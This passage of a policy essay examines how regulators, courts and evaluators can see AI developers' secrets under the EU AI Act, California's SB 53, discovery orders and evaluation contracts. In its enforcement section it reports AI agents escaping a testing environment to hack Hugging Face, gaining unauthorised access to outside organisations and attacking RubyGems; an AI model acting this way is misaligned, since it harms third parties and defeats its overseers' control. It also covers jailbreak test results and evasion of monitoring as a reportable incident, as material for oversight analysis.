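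Data exclusivity is harder to apply to AI. It works for drugs because a generic drug maker needs the FDA's approval and cannot get it by relying on protected data. An AI competitor that learned a training method could use it immediately, without a regulator's approval. A licensing law could bar competitors from using a disclosed method for a few years, but that would resemble an unexamined patent, and violations would be just as hard to detect.

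## What AI regulators can see in confidence

The European Union and California rely on laws that require developers to hand over information, because neither licenses frontier models before release. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand almost anything a developer knows about its model. California's Office of Emergency Services receives a few short reports. Government institutes in the US and UK also test models, but they need the developer's cooperation to see a model before release.

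### Three audiences under the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare different information for officials, business customers and the public. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the AI Office and national authorities can ask for technical documentation on how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, the number of parameters, the computation and energy used in training, and how the developer obtained and filtered the data. Many companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index refuse to publish these facts.

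Companies that build products on the model must receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The public gets only the training data summary described earlier.

If a developer filters dangerous biology out of its training data, the AI Office could ask for the classifier, the score threshold and the list of exempt journals. A hospital software firm that uses the model might learn that it is weak on some questions about viruses, but not what the score threshold is. The public summary does not have to explain the filter's settings.

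The duty to inform business customers applies "without prejudice" to the protection of trade secrets, so the developer can withhold some details from those customers. Article 53 contains no such qualification for the documentation that officials request, and only requires officials to keep it confidential.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and basic technical information, do not have to prepare the first two sets of documents. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations does so.

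### Requests, tests and access to weights

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance (Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024)). The AI Office can test the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

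A developer that refuses access or answers a request misleadingly can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not mention weights among the things the Commission may inspect, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how to carry out evaluations, does. It also lists source code, the computers that host the model, and tools to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission may demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. A developer might argue that these rules go further than the Act allows, though the Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad.

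The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the inspectors do. Otherwise the developer could learn what they suspect, or train its next model on their questions.

Some of the rules protect developers. Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with the developer or another AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. It must also check the expert's information security. The developer can object to an expert who lacks the required independence or expertise, and the Commission can dismiss one who fails to protect secrets.

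Because the rules allow access to the developer's own infrastructure, inspectors could examine the weights without taking a copy to Brussels.

### The duty to keep secrets

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). They must secure the data and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

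Despite the duty of confidentiality, authorities may issue warnings and may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. Article 78 also refers to the exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive, including one for revealing misconduct in the public interest.

A journalist could ask the Commission for a developer's file under the EU's general law on access to documents. That law lets the Commission refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission would probably refuse while an investigation was open, though it could become more willing to disclose later, as the European Medicines Agency did with clinical trial reports.

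### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 53 requires developers to give the AI Office documentation when it asks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and completed in July 2025, adds reports that developers send without being asked. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that do not must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

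The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework and, normally by the time it releases a model, a report on the model's risks, test results and safeguards. The AI Office receives both without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The signatory publishes summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would weaken its safeguards.

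Trade secrecy therefore affects only what the developer publishes, whereas California's SB 53 gives no official an express right to the unredacted framework.

The Code's transparency chapter includes a standard form that marks which facts are for the AI Office, national authorities or business customers. For example, the AI Office can get a model's approximate number of parameters, while business customers see only a broad size range.

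### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 but did not postpone these powers. The Commission's text of Article 53, current to 27 July 2026, marks no changes made by the package.

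On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety and security, as well as copyright and transparency. They went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the office.

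OpenAI and Anthropic were in such contact, but the Commission later asked them for more. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent requests about the incidents. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing a model from each company.

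Incident reports have been harder to get. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In September the Commission said OpenAI had sent it a report about an incident in May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German-language website (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). A spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. The Commission also knew about an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a software distribution service, but had received no formal report of it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

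OpenAI may not have broken the law by failing to report the RubyGems attack, because the EU AI Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face hack but that future incidents might escape the duty. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts also question how far the Act's powers reach when a model escapes from testing. Most of the Act's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the European market, and a model in testing may not be on any market yet.

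Staffing may limit the AI Office more than its powers do. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They could examine a few models closely but could hardly use employee-level access to check every developer's claims.

### Can developers invoke secrecy against the regulator?

Ian Gauci, a Maltese lawyer, argued before enforcement began that the AI Act fails to distinguish between publishing information and showing it to a regulator in confidence. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, he predicts that companies will cite trade secrecy to resist both. Officials may ask only for what is "strictly necessary", a term the Act does not define, while a company can call something a secret with little evidence. He expects regulators to end up in court over their right to see documents.

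The Act is clearer than Gauci suggests. Article 53 has separate rules for officials and the public, and Article 78 sets out how officials must handle trade secrets, which implies that they will receive them. His point about "strictly necessary" is stronger. If the AI Office asked for the forty failed versions of the biology filter, the developer could reply that the final version is enough to assess the risk. It might lose that argument, but developers update models every few weeks, so the model could be obsolete by the time the dispute is settled.

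Gauci wanted companies to be required to substantiate their secrecy claims within 30 days. The 2026 regulation does something similar for proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every redaction. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission may also disclose information because of an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

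These rules mainly determine which parts of other people's documents the accused developer may see. If a rival had supplied evidence, for example, the developer would get a redacted copy, and a few named outside lawyers and experts could normally read the full version under strict conditions. The rules do not give the public a way to challenge a secrecy claim.

Thomas Margoni and Leona King of KU Leuven argue in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (2026) that EU law already gives authorities the final say over secrecy. They treat a trade secret as a claim that a company must prove and an authority can review. On their reading, Article 78 of the Act restricts what officials pass on but does not reduce what the developer must disclose.

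They rely partly on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check, and the credit-scoring firm invoked trade secrecy when she asked how it had scored her. The EU's highest court held that the firm had to show the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, rather than decide for itself whether to withhold it. The authority or court would then weigh her interest in an explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy. In *Antea Polska* (2022), a dispute over public contracts, the court similarly held that authorities may not simply accept a bidder's claim that its information is secret.

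This is a good answer to a developer that tries to refuse the AI Office, but it is less certain to help anyone else. The customer in *Dun & Bradstreet* had a legal right to information about a decision that affected her, whereas the AI Act gives a novelist no personal right to inspect a developer's training records. Margoni and King argue that the same reasoning should apply to the public training summary, because the summary is meant to help copyright owners and others enforce their rights. No court has yet ruled on this.

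Under one proposal, developers would file a declaration with the authorities for each secret they claim, along with the sensitive details. Officials, and perhaps approved outsiders, could examine these in a secure computing environment. A public register would list past rulings without naming the companies, so that developers could see which claims had failed. Its proponents acknowledge that a staff shortage could make the system ineffective.

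A legislature could instead remove trade secret protection from information of great public interest. In *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, Keller and Aplin (2026) oppose such carve-outs because they would probably be uncertain, too broad and ineffective. For instance, a carve-out for "information about biological risk" might cover both a test result and the filtering rule that a competitor would like to copy. A developer could not know in advance which of its secrets a court would treat as covered.

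Julius Hattingh proposes a narrower exception to SB 53's redaction rule, limited to catastrophic risk, but a court would still have to decide what it covers in each case.

Keller and Aplin prefer to give third parties a role in protecting the public's interest in the information. This fits well with Margoni and King's proposal and lets more people check a developer's claims without revealing the secret to its competitors. But the public would still have to trust a body whose evidence it could not see, the same difficulty that arose with Tamiflu.

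### California's confidential reports

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They matter because the public transparency report is due only when a model is released, and a developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

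All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
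- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it.

The hack of Hugging Face might not have been reportable in California, because nobody seems to have been hurt and the damage was far below the billion-dollar threshold for catastrophic damage. It would have qualified only if the agent had deceived its developer in the way the fourth item describes. Even the theft of a model's weights doesn't have to be reported unless someone dies or is injured as a result. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory would have to report such a theft within five days.

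The public cannot obtain either kind of report through California's Public Records Act. The legislature explained that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. This exemption is broader than one for trade secrets because it covers the whole report, including passages that no competitor could use.

Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries on internal use. The office or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

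From 1 January 2027 the office must also publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, using anonymous and combined information that must not compromise trade secrets or security. Anonymity will be difficult because only a few companies build frontier models, and a description of an unusual incident could identify one of them. If the office receives only two or three incident reports in a year, it may be unable to publish much detail without revealing who was involved.

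### Government testing institutes

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US created a similar body within the standards agency NIST, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither began as a regulator. In August 2024 the US body announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It did not publish the agreements with the announcement, so outsiders had to infer what the agreements allowed from later reports.

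Those reports vary in how much they reveal. In May 2024 the UK institute published test results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple. All five were highly vulnerable to simple tricks for bypassing their safeguards, but customers could not tell which companies had made the models.

That November the two institutes published a joint report on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this time naming the model. They reported that the US testers had got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes can therefore publish a poor result about a named model, at least when the developer accepts it. They usually keep the most dangerous details and many of their questions secret.

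In 2025 the US institute found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and later described the episode publicly. Confidentiality served users well here, because announcing the flaws before the fix would have helped attackers. It also let OpenAI largely decide when and how the public learned about them.

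An institute can test a model without an agreement if the model's weights are public. In September 2025, the US institute published a critical evaluation that named DeepSeek and compared its models unfavourably with American ones. Developers that keep their weights secret therefore have more influence over what a government tester publishes about them before release.

Freedom of information law is unlikely to make much of this information public. In the US, Exemption 4 would probably cover what a developer gives NIST in confidence. British law exempts information that someone outside government supplied in confidence. It also has an exemption for commercial interests, which officials must weigh against the public interest.

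### Who learns of a failed safety test

Suppose the developer with the biology filter tests a new model before release and finds that it still gives expert-level help with making a pathogen. The developer adds a program that blocks such answers, repeats the test with a passing result and releases the model. Who learns of the first result depends mostly on where the developer operates and who ran the test.

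| Situation | Officials who learn of the failure | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| EU, developer signed the Code's safety chapter | AI Office, if the model report includes the first result | At most, a summary |
| EU, developer did not sign | AI Office, if it asks | Nothing specific |
| California, model released | Nobody, beyond what the developer publishes | A summary of the risk assessment |
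| California, model used only inside the company | Office of Emergency Services, in a periodic summary | Nothing |
| US or UK institute ran the test | The institute's staff | Whatever the institute publishes |

The developer may be able to leave out the failure even where it must report. It could argue that the released product includes the blocking program, so only the second test describes that product. Under SB 53, the omission might be misleading if readers would take the summary to mean that the model itself lacked the knowledge. The AI Office could ask for the full testing history, but it would need a reason to suspect an earlier result.

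The hospital software firm would probably learn only that the model refuses certain questions, which is enough to build its product but not to judge what would happen if someone got past the blocking program.

If the developer cancelled the model instead, the failure might stay entirely private. The EU's model report and California's transparency report are both tied to release, and a failed test is not in itself a critical safety incident.

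## How courts handle secret algorithms and training data

In a US lawsuit, a court can order an AI company to let its opponent see training data, source code and internal messages that no transparency law covers. The two sides exchange this evidence before trial, in a process called discovery. The people who see it usually aren't allowed to share it, so the public may learn little even when a lawsuit uncovers a great deal about a model.

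### How discovery reaches trade secrets

Under the federal rules for civil lawsuits, each side must hand over material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to what is at stake. A company can't refuse just because the material is a trade secret, but it can ask for a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it.

A judge can sanction a company that disobeys a discovery order by making it pay the other side's costs, telling the jury to assume that destroyed evidence was damaging or, in an extreme case, entering judgment against it. But a weak complaint may fail before discovery gets far, as xAI's did against OpenAI.

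### What the newspapers could inspect

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other newspapers and many authors sued too, and a judicial panel consolidated many of the cases in Manhattan in 2025. By November 2026 the publishers were asserting copyright in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). To prove the copying, they had to search the training data for their articles.

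Authors suing OpenAI in California had already negotiated terms for searching its training data. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) describes a secured computer without internet access at OpenAI's San Francisco office. Visitors had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and could take notes, but could not copy training data into them. OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers and experts two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on which to run searches.

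Microsoft agreed to more elaborate rules for the data used in post-training, the stage that adjusts a model after its main training. *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, put the data on a secured laptop in a locked room. Inspectors had to give five days' notice, show photo identification and leave their phones outside. Microsoft could watch them from outside the room, but only to check that they weren't copying anything. Inspectors could leave searches running overnight. Their notes could record how often an article appeared and how closely it matched, but not the text itself. To use a passage in a court filing, they had to save it in a folder, and Microsoft then had seven business days to supply a labelled copy or object.

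These rules suit a copyright case quite well, because an expert can show that a million articles were in the data with file names and match counts, without a copy of the data. They would suit an open-ended investigation less well, because inspectors normally had to supply any extra software a week in advance and get Microsoft's approval, which is awkward for someone who doesn't yet know what they are looking for.

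The same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) limited who could read the most sensitive documents, which the parties mark "attorneys' eyes only". Outside lawyers could read them, as could experts who signed an undertaking and up to five of each party's own lawyers, provided those lawyers had no role in its competitive or editorial decisions. The order restricts editorial roles because the plaintiffs also report on the defendants. Even these in-house lawyers needed permission to read agreements with third parties, which fell into a stricter category. The Times sells licences to its own articles, so it would gain from knowing what OpenAI had paid another publisher.

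The rules for source code in the authors' lawsuits were even stricter. *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (Wang, 2025) limited access to outside lawyers and three outside experts, who could print no more than 50 consecutive pages.

### The erased searches and the sanctions motion

On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines. The newspapers' team had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month (Slashdot's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence in New York Times Copyright Lawsuit*, relaying a TechCrunch report). OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers could not show where OpenAI had used their articles to build its models and had to start again. They told the judge they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was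 intentional (MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*).

OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times requested a settings change that wiped a temporary drive, which the Times was wrongly using for storage. On either account, the training data survived. The newspapers were vulnerable because they did their work on machines that OpenAI controlled.

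A more serious dispute began in July 2026, when the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions against OpenAI. They accused it of misrepresenting its ability to search its own training data and of hiding collections of user conversations that it had already stripped of identifying details and made searchable. They say this came to light only when Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI witness, testified a second time. According to the motion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026), the court ordered the second deposition because Monaco was unprepared for the first and OpenAI had obstructed it.

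OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right because the public version of the testimony is largely redacted (*New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anyone who requests data from a company depends on the company's description of what it has. Unlike a journalist or university researcher, a court can at least put an employee under oath and call the employee back if the answers are poor.

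### The fight over user conversations

The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT's logs, which record what users asked and what the model answered. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission. Whether copying is fair depends partly on whether it harms the market for the original. The logs could show how often ChatGPT repeated articles or gave users a substitute for reading them.

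In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had chosen to delete (Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order, reasoning that some users might delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025)). The duty to keep new logs ended by agreement that September (Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025)).

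The parties then disputed how many logs OpenAI had to hand over. According to OpenAI, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute narrowed to a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, which excluded business customers (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025)). OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected the offer and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million.

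In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI objected that courts don't let people who sue Google read the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. The objection is reasonable, since ChatGPT's users are not parties to the case and many had told it private things. But a search run by OpenAI would find only what OpenAI searched for. If it turned up 2,000 conversations that repeated an article, or one in 10,000, the newspapers could not check whether it had missed another 20,000 in which ChatGPT had paraphrased the article closely enough to replace it.

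Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). He found that she had properly weighed privacy against relevance, given the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. She also ordered the company to hand over parts of its president's journal (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

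### What reached the public

Lawyers exchange most discovery material privately, and the public has no right to see it. But US courts presume that the public may read what judges rely on, so a party that wants to seal a document filed to support or oppose a motion has to give a good reason. Under the protective order in the authors' cases, marking a document confidential does not entitle anyone to file it under seal.

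In September 2026 the court unsealed a memorandum by the publishers that quoted internal messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that publishers faced an "existential threat" from products that were "largely substitutive". Brent Hecht, a Microsoft director, had called the copying perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history" (Katz (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*). The publishers chose these quotations to support their case, and the remarks might hurt the companies before a jury. But no competitor could use them to build a better model, so trade secrecy was a poor reason to keep them sealed.

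Judges sometimes refuse to seal company records when disclosure would cause embarrassment rather than competitive harm. In January 2025, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Meta's request to seal messages about its use of LibGen, a large pirate library. He wrote that the request was "designed to avoid negative publicity".

*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how much discovery can reveal about the sources of training data. When three authors sued in August 2024, they relied on Books3, a collection of pirated books inside a public dataset that Anthropic had acknowledged using. Discovery uncovered far more, and Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling stated that Anthropic had downloaded at least five million copies of books from LibGen and at least two million from another pirate library. It had later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown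 away the paper.

Based on these facts, Alsup held that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to its $1.5 billion settlement within three months. The settlement could not make the sources secret again because Alsup had already described them in a public opinion. The court unsealed more documents about the scanning project in January 2026. The settlement did prevent a trial, at which Anthropic's staff would have had to explain their choices in open court.

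### Secret algorithms that affect someone's rights

Plaintiffs in copyright cases want to know what data a model was trained on, while people in another group of cases want to know how a program reached a decision about them.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. When the judge sentenced him to six years in prison, he mentioned Loomis's high risk scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether someone will commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept secret how the program weighed factors. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, partly because he could not check whether the scores were accurate.

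In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's due process challenge to the use of a COMPAS risk score at his sentencing. It reasoned that he could check the answers entered into the program, many of which he had given himself, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court did not order Northpointe, which made COMPAS, to disclose anything. It required future presentence reports with COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including one that Northpointe treats its method as proprietary, but a judge cannot tell from that warning how much to discount the score.

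Checking the inputs is also less useful than the court suggested. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was sure that one answer on his COMPAS form was wrong. He could not show that the mistake had changed his score because he did not know how much weight the answer carried.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers sued to stop their district from using performance scores that nobody could verify, and Judge Stephen Smith let their claim that this violated their right to due process go to trial. The district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it dismissed teachers partly on that basis. SAS kept its code secret even from the district. Smith noted that the district would not promptly correct a known error, since recalculating one teacher's score might change everyone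 else's.

Smith did not think SAS should have to disclose its code. He wrote that if a public body makes important decisions with a secret algorithm that teachers cannot challenge, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 of the union's legal fees. The teachers got most of what they wanted without the public learning anything about how the software worked.

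In a criminal case, the output of a secret program may be the main evidence. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors used a program called TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to a fatal shooting. TrueAllele calculates how likely it is that a person contributed to a mixed DNA sample. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code. The maker, Cybergenetics, offered a restricted inspection that would make the defence expert liable for $1 million if any secret leaked. It also argued that reading the 170,000 lines of code would be pointless because it would take eight and a half years at ten lines an hour.

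The trial judge sided with the company, but the appeals court ordered disclosure of the code and its development records under a protective order. It held that a judge could not properly decide whether the program was reliable enough to use as evidence unless the defence could examine how the program carried out the underlying science.

### Wexler's argument against a trade secret privilege

Many states recognise a limited trade secret privilege, which is a right to withhold trade secrets from evidence in court. In a 2015 California murder case, an appeals court relied on this privilege to overturn an order that would have given the defence the code for the TrueAllele software. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a wider pattern in which courts defer to software and deny defendants the code behind the evidence used to convict them.

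Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege. Trade secret law exists to stop unfair competition, and criminal defendants are not going to compete with the developers of forensic software. If a defence expert might, a protective order can limit how the expert uses the information, as in lawsuits between companies. The privilege also makes defendants prove that they need the information before they have seen it, which is difficult because a defendant who suspects a bug can rarely say which line of code it is in. Wexler adds that ordinary rules already let judges refuse irrelevant or oppressive requests, so the privilege matters mainly when the evidence would have been useful.

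Companies reply that they are not parties to these cases. Cybergenetics did not choose to prosecute Pickett, yet it could lose its most valuable asset if a single expert in any of hundreds of cases were careless with its code. It might then stop selling to police laboratories, which would also deprive innocent suspects of evidence that could clear them. Companies also say that people can find out whether a program works by testing it on samples whose contributors are known, but not by reading hundreds of pages of code.

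The argument about testing is stronger, but it holds only if the tests covered the kind of sample in the case and used the same version of the program. New York City's crime laboratory had developed its own DNA program, and in 2016 a federal judge ordered it to show the code to a defence expert. The expert found a function that discarded some of the data and that the laboratory's published descriptions did not mention. The laboratory said the effect was minor, but whether or not it was, nobody outside the laboratory could have raised the question without seeing the code. ProPublica later persuaded the judge to lift the protective order and published the code.

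Leaks are a real risk, but parties in civil cases already share secret material under safeguards. In a dispute about money, Microsoft let a newspaper's experts search training data in a locked room. It would be odd to give less access to a defendant facing decades in prison. Wexler's argument therefore seems right for code that produces evidence. It is weaker for requests that go well beyond the program's role in the case, but she would let judges refuse those anyway.

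### Explanations in place of code in Europe

Most European courts don't allow discovery as broad as American courts do, so litigants depend heavily on statutory rights. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer who was refused a phone contract worth about €10 a month relied on the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

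The EU Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring firm had to explain to a woman it had scored, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Sending her the formula would not be enough, because few people could make sense of it. The court suggested that the firm might tell her how different data would have changed the result. For instance, it could say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for five years instead of one.

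An explanation like that reveals something about the formula, and a competitor who collected thousands of them could reconstruct part of it. If the firm objects for this reason, a data protection authority or court weighs her interest in access against the firm's interest in secrecy and decides how much she learns. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The court held that a member state may not decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

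This approach would have helped Loomis and Rodríguez, who mostly needed to know which facts had counted against them and by how much. It would have helped Pickett less, because an explanation of how a program is supposed to work does not reveal a bug. The approach also helps only people who are subject to automated decisions with serious effects.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give people injured by software, including AI systems, another way to obtain evidence. It is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with measures to protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can keep its secret by refusing, but the court will then presume that the product was defective.

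### How far litigation can open a frontier model

Discovery reaches deeper into a company than any other route, but the claim determines what a litigant can obtain. If a journal publisher sued the developer that filters dangerous biology out of its training data for copyright infringement, it could probably find out whether its articles were on the list of exempt journals. It would have no claim to the filter's score threshold or the forty failed versions, since neither has anything to do with copying. Someone injured in an attack that the model had assisted could ask for all of it, but only after the filter had failed.

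Protective orders normally forbid experts from using what they learn in a case for any other purpose, so an expert who found a safety problem while searching for copied articles could not report it to a regulator unless the judge changed the order. The lawyers could ask for that change, but the company would probably oppose it.

Lawsuits are also slow for a technology that changes every few months. The Times was still waiting for a ruling on fair use nearly three years after it sued, and the conversations in the sample of 20 million were two to four years old. Few novelists, and hardly any prisoners, could pay even a fraction of the Times's legal costs. O'Brien and Noveck report that it had spent more than $28 million on litigation against AI companies by July 2026, including its suit against Perplexity.

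A company that fears what a trial would reveal can usually offer money to settle, and the plaintiff is entitled to accept. Protective orders then typically require the plaintiff to return or destroy the confidential material. Judges can make more of this information public by deciding sealing disputes early and setting out the important facts in their opinions, as Judge Alsup did before Anthropic settled.

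## What outside evaluators and employees may see and say

An outsider can examine an AI company's secrets without suing if the company agrees. Developers increasingly invite third-party evaluators, organisations that test models or check developers' safety claims. The evaluators sign contracts that control what they see and how much they can disclose. Employees see more than any evaluator and sign similar contracts, but the law lets them report some things despite those contracts.

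### How a confidentiality agreement works

A developer can show an evaluator a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection. An evaluator who passed the secret to a rival would be liable for misappropriation as well as breach of contract. Such agreements usually define which information is confidential, limit its use to the evaluation, and require the evaluator to return or destroy it afterwards.

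Evaluators need security of their own, especially if they work with several rivals. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information could appear in the public report.

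A contract can protect the secret but make the evaluation nearly useless. Suppose the developer that filters dangerous biology out of its training data gives an evaluator two days of black-box access to the finished chatbot, meaning access only to its inputs and outputs. The evaluator might find that the chatbot refuses to discuss pathogens, but could not tell whether the filter had removed the knowledge or a separate program was blocking the answers. With white-box access, which includes the weights and internal workings, the evaluator could look for the knowledge directly. If it also had the developer's records, it could check whether the forty failed versions of the filter failed for the reasons the company gave. It could then publish how well the filter worked without revealing the score threshold.

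The timing of access matters too. Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final model shortly before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some dangers depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and evaluators cannot learn this from a chatbot's answers.

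The only external investigation of that hack took place under very restrictive terms. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

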